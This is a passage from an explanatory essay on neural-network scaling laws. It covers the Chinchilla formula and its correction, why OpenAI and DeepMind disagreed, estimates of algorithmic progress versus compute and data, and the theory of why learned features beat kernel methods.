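DeepMind then repeated the exercise on a larger scale and reached a different conclusion. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their methods, they set nine computing budgets, trained networks of many different sizes within each, and plotted the final loss against size. Small networks did badly because they had too few parameters, and large ones did badly because the budget ran out after too little text. The loss was lowest at a size in between. The best numbers of parameters and tokens both grew as about the square root of the budget, so with ten times the computing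 power, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

For the amount of computing used to train Gopher, this implied a network about a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text. DeepMind built this network with 70 billion parameters, trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, and named it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. The two also differed in their optimizer and some numerical details, and DeepMind's tests on smaller networks showed that those changes helped, so the improvement did not come entirely from the new proportions.

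### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

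These constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs, and found that the formula did not fit them. The formula also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. DeepMind had reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The errors had two causes. DeepMind had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset, and its fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which give a best ratio of about 20.

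The formula can estimate the effect of having too little data or too few parameters. The first case below is Chinchilla, and the others cut either its data or its parameters to a thousandth.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | E | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published | 70 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 1.129 | 2.90 |
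| Corrected | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Corrected | 70 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.941 | 2.84 |
| Corrected | 70 million | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.901 | 0.075 | 2.79 |

A loss of 1.97 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 2.84 means about 6%. Removing 99.9% of the data raises the loss by almost exactly as much as removing 99.9% of the parameters, so this formula does not show whether data or network size mattered more in making the modern language model possible.

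The calculation extrapolates the formula a long way. A network with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 billion tokens has only 0.02 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because their losses were much higher than the formula predicts, so the true loss in the second case would probably be higher than 2.84. The formula also assumes that the network is trained on its text about once, so it does not cover training on repeated data.

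### Why the two laboratories disagreed

OpenAI and DeepMind ran similar experiments on similar networks but gave quite different advice on how to spend millions of dollars. DeepMind blamed OpenAI's learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size shrinks during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Over more than 900 training runs, they reproduced OpenAI's result and then changed one thing at a time. That result is expressed as an exponent, the power of the computing budget by which the best number of parameters grows.

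| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also count the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also fit the step-size schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Constant step size after warm-up, with step and batch size tuned for each network | 0.50 |

The starting figure is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI had partly corrected its published exponent for batch size. The warm-up is the opening period of training, when the size of the steps grows from near zero. OpenAI's warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, by which point the smallest networks should already have finished training. The learning-rate schedule, which DeepMind had suspected, made little difference.

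Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and OpenAI had left these out of N. They are a tiny share of the parameters in a huge network, but about half in one with 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song left the same numbers out of DeepMind's formula and looked only at networks of OpenAI's sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left these numbers out.

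The two explanations overlap, and both rest on errors that are large in small networks and vanish in big ones. Extrapolation over a modest range can work well. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes predictions for full-sized networks that were accurate to within about 5%, based on runs with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. But extrapolating to GPT-3 meant going much further, since it was over a hundred times larger than any network in OpenAI's experiment.

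Later work has mostly supported DeepMind's advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and found that the advice still held. The exact curve is less certain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their results. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both laboratories' versions. It predicted distant cases about as well as the Chinchilla formula when both were fitted to one full grid of runs, and with about a sixth of the error when both were fitted to a sparser set.

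### Past the optimum

Few developers now follow the 20-token rule, because it minimises only the cost of training. A company that expects billions of questions cares more about the cost of answering them, which depends on the number of parameters. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 17.5 times the number of tokens set by the rule, and that Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the number set by the rule.

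Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. According to the corrected formula, a network with the ideal proportions could have reached the same loss with about 3.7 × 10²⁴, but it would have had some 180 billion parameters and needed two and a half times as much computation for every token it processed. These figures are only indicative, because the formula's constants come from DeepMind's text and networks. This trade-off between computation in training and in use explains why the demand for text has grown faster than the Chinchilla rule alone would require.

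Since 2024, developers have also scaled up thinking time and reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out. A reasoning model uses its thinking time to write out many intermediate steps before it answers, which takes extra computing for each question. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it published graphs showing that the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used for each. The model got 74% of the problems right with a single attempt at each, and 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used.

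A score can't rise past 100%, so these trends must eventually level off. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and others fitted S-shaped curves to reinforcement-learning runs that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Some training recipes levelled off at lower scores than others, so extra computing could not make up for a poor recipe. These results came more than a decade after AlexNet and don't help explain why neural networks revived. Reinforcement learning does make the use of computing power less dependent on collected data, because the model produces its own attempts and people need to supply only the problems and a way to check the answers.

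### What a lower loss buys

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, but users care about how well it performs tasks. By the corrected formula, Gopher's loss should be about 2.00 and Chinchilla's 1.97. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on the exam questions. It did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. Some of these tests are short enough that chance could explain a drop of that size. Still, a developer who knew only the two losses could not have predicted which subjects would improve, or by how much.

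### Scale needs a design that can use it

Simpler methods also improve regularly with more data, so the regularity of these curves does not show that scale alone explains the success of neural networks. Hestness and colleagues read Banko and Brill's 2001 results as a power law, and the error rates for naive Bayes at a million and a billion words imply a β of about 0.17 for "then" and "than" and 0.09 for "among" and "between". These values are similar to those for deep networks on language in the Baidu tests, but the tasks differ, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

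A better design might only lower the line, which would give a fixed advantage, or it might also make the line steeper, which would give an advantage that grows with scale. Hestness and colleagues found designs that lowered the line but none that changed its slope. Two quite different recurrent designs for next-word prediction had values of β within about 1% of each other, as did two speech designs.

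Their tests of language did not include the transformer. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with the LSTM and found the two equally good at predicting tokens near the start of a passage, but the LSTM fell behind further in, where there was more earlier text to use. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the slopes for the two designs and found that they differ. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much training compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Their networks had at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, so the result may not hold for models of that size. If the difference in slopes persists, though, a researcher who compared the two designs on a 1990s workstation would have seen little reason to prefer the transformer.

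## Splitting progress into data, computing power and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much training compute was saved by a single design change, from the LSTM to the transformer. Other researchers have tried to express all algorithmic progress since 2012 as one figure, and to divide the improvement of neural networks into shares for algorithms, computing power and data. "Algorithms" here covers network designs as well as training methods. The published shares differ widely, mostly because the researchers counted different things as data and worked with networks of very different sizes.

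### Measuring a better method in units of computing

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old design needs 1,000 units of compute to get its error down to 20% and a new one needs 250, the new design has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. With ten times as much compute as well, the new design should perform as well as the old one would with 40 times as much. Researchers call the compute used multiplied by the gain "effective compute". Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the increase are calculated with logarithms. The better design accounts for log 4 / log 40 = 38% of the increase, and the extra compute for the other 62%.

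This arithmetic assumes that the new design needs a quarter of the computing power at every network size. If it saves half on small networks and nine-tenths on large ones, its gain depends on the network's size and can't be given as a single number.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the operations that well-known image networks needed to match a retrained AlexNet on ImageNet. The retrained AlexNet put the right category among its five guesses for 79.1% of pictures. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet to do the same. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper over the same years.

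| Network | Saving in passes through the pictures | Saving in arithmetic per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

GoogLeNet does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needs an eleventh of the passes. EfficientNet needs about 4 passes, compared with AlexNet's 90. Hernandez and Brown call this reduction in passes "data efficiency", which is a little confusing because every network trained on the same 1.2 million pictures.

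They credit the savings mainly to sparser connections, automated searches for good designs, better proportions, residual connections (which add a block's input to its output) and batch normalization (which rescales the values inside the network for each batch). They ran few tests that isolated one change. In one, they removed batch normalization from ShuffleNet and could not get the network to learn.

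The figure of 44 depends on small decisions. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30. The newer networks' published training schedules cut the step size sharply after 30 passes, and many of the networks matched AlexNet's accuracy immediately afterwards. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, the measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold.

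### Giving the calendar credit for algorithms

A target such as AlexNet's accuracy says nothing about the value of more pictures. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected published ImageNet results instead and fitted a formula to them:

accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = c₀ + c₁ × (years since 2012) + c₂ × log(training compute)

d = d₀ + d₁ × (years since 2012) + d₂ × log(number of pictures)

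The sigmoid σ keeps each factor between 0 and 1. For AlexNet, the fitted factors are 0.71 and 0.86, which multiply to give an accuracy of 61%, close to its actual single-guess accuracy of about 63%.

Nothing in the formula describes an algorithm. Whatever made a network of 2016 better than one of 2012 with equal computing power and equally many pictures counts as algorithmic progress, and the year stands in for all of it. Erdil and Besiroglu then divided the credit with a Shapley decomposition:

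| From | To | Algorithms | Computing power | More pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none added |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14, a vision transformer | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e, a larger vision transformer | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

The share for data is zero in the first row because AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same ImageNet pictures. The share reflects only growth in data between the two networks, so it would be zero even if both needed ImageNet to succeed. Where the later network trained on more pictures, the share for data was between 12% and 28%.

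The shares for data are also the least certain. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to random resamples of their collection, about one fit in twenty gave absurd values for data until they added an assumption that the effects were modest. They estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. But when they measured the halving time directly at fixed levels of accuracy, it fell from about eight months at 60% to under one month at 88%. An old network may never reach 88% however long it trains, in which case the calculated gain is infinite.

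Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did something similar for text, using 231 models with known scores on standard test passages. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each passing year act like extra parameters or extra text:

L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. The fit suggests that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Continuing at that rate from 2014 to 2023 would give a 22,000-fold gain, a figure that has been widely cited.

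This estimate is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues say that their data contain no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold. Their 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 22 months gives about five halvings, or a 30-fold gain. A halving time of 2 months gives 54 halvings, or a gain of about 10¹⁶-fold, though Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end of the interval. An earlier version of the paper gave a narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

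Computing budgets grew roughly a millionfold over the same nine years. Set against a 22,000-fold gain, that gives computing 58% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. The Shapley shares, which measure the fall in predicted error instead, favour scale more strongly:

| From | To | More parameters | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
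| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |

Ho and colleagues count larger models and more training text together as "compute scaling", to which they credit 60% to 95% of the improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu put additional images in a separate column. The claim that computing power explains most of the progress in language models therefore includes the effect of larger datasets. The last column is also ambiguous. A network may have needed less text because it learned better or because it was trained on better text, and Ho and colleagues say their formula cannot distinguish the two.

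Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a deeper problem, which is that the formula assumes every laboratory in a given year has equally good algorithms. In reality some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and a laboratory probably considers the quality of its algorithms when it decides how much data to use. If two laboratories reach the same loss in the same year, one with good algorithms and a billion tokens and the other with poor algorithms and ten billion, a fit to their models suggests that ten times the data brings no benefit. The fit then attributes too little of the progress in later years to extra data and too much to better algorithms. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the bias runs the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a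 year came out as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the rate of progress. Their fit gives an exponent of about 0.04 for data, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. The estimated rate has this exponent in its denominator, so it could be nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, dividing it by nine would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Whitfill calls the factor of nine very much a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. A threefold gain is also hard to reconcile with experiments, which show larger gains even on tiny networks.

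In a later essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He finds estimates across the literature ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, which includes the training that follows language-model pretraining, is tenfold a year, though he says this could easily change. He also finds the figure odd, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released nearly six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient, even though the two designs are not that different.

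### Changing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or competing version, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a newer non-linearity | 1.17 |
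| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| Rescaling values before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Different schedules for the step size | less than 1.05 |

The combined gain from these changes is also smaller than their separate estimates predict. Multiplying the estimates for the changes since the original transformer gives a 3.55-fold gain in efficiency, but a transformer with all the old parts was 1.33 times less efficient than the modern one. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain is 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing one old part in a modern model to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did, because nothing else in it suits the engine, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's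 value.

The switch from the LSTM to the transformer behaved differently, because its value grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to what remained:

reducible loss = k / C^α

C is the training compute, and α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match the transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. When the transformer's compute grows 10-fold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold, so the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold. The transformer with the older parts had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one. Replacing those parts, at least as a group, therefore seems to bring a roughly fixed gain, regardless of compute.

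This would explain why estimates of the transformer's efficiency gain differ so much. Ho and colleagues put it at a factor of 9.6, Hernandez and Brown found a factor of 61 in machine translation, and Gundlach and colleagues get about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017.

They estimated the total for 2023 by extending their lines to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that budget, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, and the later switch from OpenAI's balance between parameters and text to DeepMind's accounts for a further 3.7-fold gain. The remaining improvements contribute a factor of about 2.6, which includes a published estimate for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token. Multiplying these factors gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives over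 ten years.

The estimate of 3,360 is no more reliable than the 22,000. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 10¹⁷ operations, and the estimate extrapolates to about 100,000 times as much computation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they made the same change another way, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. An earlier version of the paper estimated more than 20,000, for a somewhat larger amount of computation.

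The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. The field spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better scaling methods might narrow the gap. Published results cannot settle the matter either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure algorithmic progress from them, but had too few starting models of different sizes to test whether gains depend on scale.

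### More text or better text

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, but they cite a September 2026 study that did. Its two researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText. They trained small language models on combinations of recipe and text. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

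With 10¹⁹ operations per run, six years of better text brought a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. The experimenters regard the two as mostly independent because a model that added a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each text collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures suggest more overlap. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but changing both together brought about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

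"Data" in this experiment refers mainly to the quality of the text, whereas in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula it refers to the number of pictures. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ operations calls for a network of about 290 million parameters and 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the smallest collection, has 9 billion, so no run was short of text. The 12-fold gain must therefore come almost entirely from higher-quality text. Most of the newer collections were selected from Common Crawl with better filters.

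A collection's measured quality also depends on the test. The Pile, one of the newer collections, includes patents, computer code and legal opinions, and it did much worse than OpenWebText on these questions about everyday English. A programming test might have reversed the order. A larger comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, with up to 10²² operations per run, found most older web collections within a factor of three of one another, though the researchers who made the comparison claim a tenfold gain for their own collection.

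The experimenters think the main contribution of work on models was to make large amounts of computing usable, and they warn against concluding that this work hardly mattered. As networks grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes impossibly slow. Much research on models went into removing these obstacles, and a small run that would never have met them can't show the benefit. Filtering may also matter less for large networks, which have capacity for mediocre text and need so much text that a strict filter would mean training on the same pages dozens of times.

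Some improvements in data come from computing power used earlier. In distillation, a small network learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, an earlier language model, with about 3% of the computing power used to train BERT. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if the computing power used to train BERT is left out.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes tries to explain the full drop in the cost of training a model that performs like GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for programming that suits the chips and 8 for better training text. He chose these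 factors so that they multiply to 600 and did not measure them separately.

### When a method pays only at scale

Byrnes also gives a simple example of how a yearly rate of algorithmic progress can mislead. If the field had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of its networks, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing. A study that compared each year's models with LSTMs would then have reported steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody was improving the algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues quantify this effect for a series of ever larger modern transformers, whose efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers of the same size.

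*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme formula for such cases, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If algorithms (A) and computing (T) both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, because there is too little computing to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 gives 1,000, and raising both gives 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, a Shapley decomposition credits computing with 75% of the improvement and algorithms with 25%. Those shares follow from the method's rules but are nearly useless as a guide, since the better algorithms add nothing without the extra computing and multiply capability by ten with it. Real networks are less extreme, but the transformer's growing advantage is an example of the same effect.

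The shares also depend on whether the question is how the best models got better or how good models got cheaper. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes more than 100% of the rise in exam scores from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to scale, which is possible because other terms in the sum are negative. It attributes the shrinking of models that keep roughly the same score to methods, about half of them shared across the industry and half particular to one company.

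All of these studies start in 2012 or later, when neural networks had already succeeded. Hernandez and Brown start with AlexNet and acknowledge that this leaves out the progress AlexNet itself represented. They suspect that the first system to achieve something new often saves far more computing power than later refinements do, perhaps a hundredfold or more. Measuring AlexNet's gain would require estimating how much computing power Fisher vectors would have needed to match it, which is far more than anyone tried. Karpathy's four runs on a few thousand handwritten digits are still the closest thing to a measured split for the years when neural networks were failing.

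## Theories of why neural networks gain so much from data

Every method could use the extra data. Support vector machines could be trained on the same ImageNet pictures as AlexNet, and Google counted n-grams in more text than GPT-3 was trained on. Theorists have two main explanations for why neural networks still gained the most. The first is that a network can process millions of examples with less computation than a kernel method needs. The second is that a network learns which aspects of the input matter, while other methods use features that somebody chose in advance. The difference in computation explains rather little of the gain. Learned features explain more, but the proofs cover networks far simpler than AlexNet.

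### The cost of comparing every pair

A kernel method classifies a new example x by its similarity to the n training examples:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + a_nK(x, x_n)

K is the kernel, a fixed formula for similarity, and training sets only the numbers a₁ to a_n. To set them exactly, the program has to compare every training example with every other. For the 1.2 million pictures of the ImageNet contest, the table of comparisons has 1.44 trillion entries. At four bytes each, they fill nearly 6 terabytes, or half that if the program stores each pair once. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that AlexNet has 60 million parameters. At four bytes each, these fill about 240 megabytes. Ten times as many pictures would make the table a hundred times larger, while the network could stay the same size, though each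 pass through the pictures would take ten times as long.

There are ways around the table. Lu, May and colleagues (2014), in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, mention a support vector machine that coped with 8 million examples by choosing carefully which ones to train on. They themselves used random features, an idea of Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht. Each feature is a wave with a random direction ω and a random shift b:

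feature = √(2/D) × cos(ω·x + b)

The program computes D features for each example, where D is perhaps 50,000. Multiplying two examples' corresponding features and adding the products gives a total close to their kernel similarity. The program therefore doesn't need to compute the similarity of each pair. It can train a linear classifier on the features instead, and the computation grows only in proportion to the amount of data.

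Lu and colleagues compared the result with networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer:

| Task | Kernel with random features | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 6.75 million training images | 0.85% wrong | 0.69% wrong |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 42.2% wrong | 43.3% wrong |
| Bengali speech | 70.0% of words wrong | 69.5% of words wrong |
| Cantonese speech | 65.7% of characters wrong | 66.3% of characters wrong |

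The results are nearly equal, and the training times were similar if pretraining is excluded. On the Bengali recordings, a kernel model with 25,000 features took about five hours to train on one graphics chip. A four-layer network took slightly less, plus 12 hours of layer-wise pretraining.

So the amount of computation was a real barrier for kernels, but removing that barrier only brought them level with plain networks. Lu and colleagues left out convolutional networks because these have knowledge of images built in. Cireşan's group had used one in 2011 to reach a 19.5% error on CIFAR-10, less than half of either figure in the table. The 2012 ImageNet contest is also evidence against computation as the explanation. The losing entries used linear classifiers, which needed no table of pairs and processed all 1.2 million pictures, but they still finished ten points behind.

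### When time runs out before the data

There is a subtler argument about cost, which concerns how precisely a program should train. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a learner's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error arises because even the model's best settings can't match reality. Estimation error comes from having a limited number of examples. Optimization error comes from stopping before the training error reaches its minimum.

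A program with few examples and plenty of time may as well train until the optimization error is negligible. But when time is scarce, it makes little sense to minimize the training error to six decimal places on half the data if minimizing it roughly on all the data takes as long, because the training error is only an estimate of the error on new examples.

Bottou and Bousquet worked out how long gradient descent needs to bring the avoidable error down to a small amount ε, beyond what the choice of model imposes:

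full gradient descent: time grows as (1/ε)^(1/α) × log²(1/ε)

stochastic gradient descent: time grows as 1/ε

Here α lies between ½ and 1 and describes how fast the estimation error falls with more examples. Halving ε doubles the time the stochastic method needs. Full gradient descent goes through every example before each step, and its time more than doubles at best and more than quadruples at worst. Of the methods compared, the stochastic ones were the worst at minimising the training error but the best at reducing the error on new examples.

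This is a good reason to train on huge datasets with rough steps, as people had done with neural networks since the 1980s, but a weaker reason to prefer neural networks. The proof assumes an error surface with a single valley and an output that is linear in the parameters, which describes a linear classifier on fixed features, not a deep network. Bottou and Bousquet also left out the approximation error because dealing with it would have raised "the thorny issue of feature selection", which is where networks and rival methods differ most.

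### Learning which directions matter

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) compared two ways of training a network with one enormous hidden layer. The first fixes the hidden weights at random and trains only the output weights, which is a kernel method if the size of the output weights is suitably limited. The second trains the hidden weights as well, so the features can adapt to the task.

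The comparison turns on directions. A direction is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as the brightness of the top half of a picture minus that of the bottom half. Suppose there are d inputs, but the right answer depends on only s directions, and nobody knows which. Bach's guarantee for the network with trained hidden weights is an error that shrinks roughly as

1 / n^(1/(s+3))

If the hidden weights are fixed, the guarantee depends on the number of inputs, d, instead of the number of relevant directions, s. With 100 inputs and one relevant direction, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many examples for the network that learns its hidden weights, and 2¹⁰³ times as many, about 10³¹, for the kernel method, which keeps them fixed.

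These are upper limits on the error, so the kernel's actual error might be lower. Bach's method for training the adaptive network has to find the best possible new hidden unit at each step, and he could not find an algorithm certain to do so in a reasonable time. Whether ordinary gradient descent could find the right directions remained open.

In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) proved the title's claim in a restricted setting. Each input consists of d independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions in the input space.

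- A kernel method needs about d^p examples.
- A two-layer ReLU network needs about d²r + dr^p.

Suppose there are 100 inputs and the target is the fourth power of the first, x₁⁴. The kernel then needs about 100⁴ = 100 million examples, and the network needs about 100² + 100 = 10,100. Both figures leave out constants, which can be large. The kernel needs so many examples because it has to estimate every coefficient of a degree-four polynomial in 100 variables, including the ones that are zero. Such a polynomial has about 4.6 million coefficients, so 100 million is only a rough figure.

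The network avoids this in its very first step. At the start of training, the gradient for a hidden unit with random weights w points roughly along H × w, where H is the table of the target's average second derivatives. The second derivative of x₁⁴ with respect to x₁ is 12x₁², which averages 12. All the other entries are zero, so

H × w = (12w₁, 0, 0, …, 0)

One large training step erases the old random weights and makes every hidden unit depend almost entirely on the first input. The output layer then only has to fit a curve in one variable. The first step uses most of the 10,100 examples because a random unit starts with a small weight on any one input, and it takes that many examples for the signal to stand out from the noise.

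The features are also reusable. In Damian and colleagues' analysis, retraining the output layer for a new target that depends on the same directions takes only about r^p examples, however many inputs there are. R-CNN similarly reused features that a network had learned from ImageNet. However, the analysis assumes that the inputs are Gaussian noise, which photographs do not resemble.

The trick fails if the average curvature is zero. For the target x₁³ − 3x₁, the second derivative is 6x₁, which averages to zero, so the first step has no direction to follow. Damian and colleagues argue that gradient descent may need about d^(p/2) examples for some targets of this kind.

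Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, reduced the requirement to roughly d examples, close to the minimum for any method. They train the hidden layer for many steps, each of which multiplies a direction by its strength. Suppose two useful directions have strengths 1 and 0.8, and a spurious one, produced by chance in the data, has 0.3. After five steps they stand at 1, 0.33 and 0.002, so the spurious one is negligible. After thirty, the weaker useful direction has also shrunk to 0.001, so training has to stop in between. Zhang and colleagues expect a suitable measure of error to handle many targets whose curvature averages to zero, but their result excludes targets in which the network must find one direction before it can detect the next. This exclusion matters because people usually think deep networks are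 good at building one feature on another.

### When kernels keep up

The starkest gap in this literature between neural networks and kernel methods is in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019), where the target is the output of a single hidden unit. With d inputs, gradient descent learns the target from about d log d examples, or roughly 460 for 100 inputs if constants are ignored. For the same 100 inputs, a kernel method that treats all directions alike learns only the part of the target that a quadratic formula can capture when given 100,000 examples, and it needs over a million to learn the cubic part as well.

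It is fair to object that this contest is rigged. The target is itself a neuron, and the inputs are pure noise, with nothing to tell a kernel where to look. Kernels do quite well on many real datasets. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, set out to explain both facts, and their answer is an "effective dimension":

effective dimension = the larger of d₀ and d/r²

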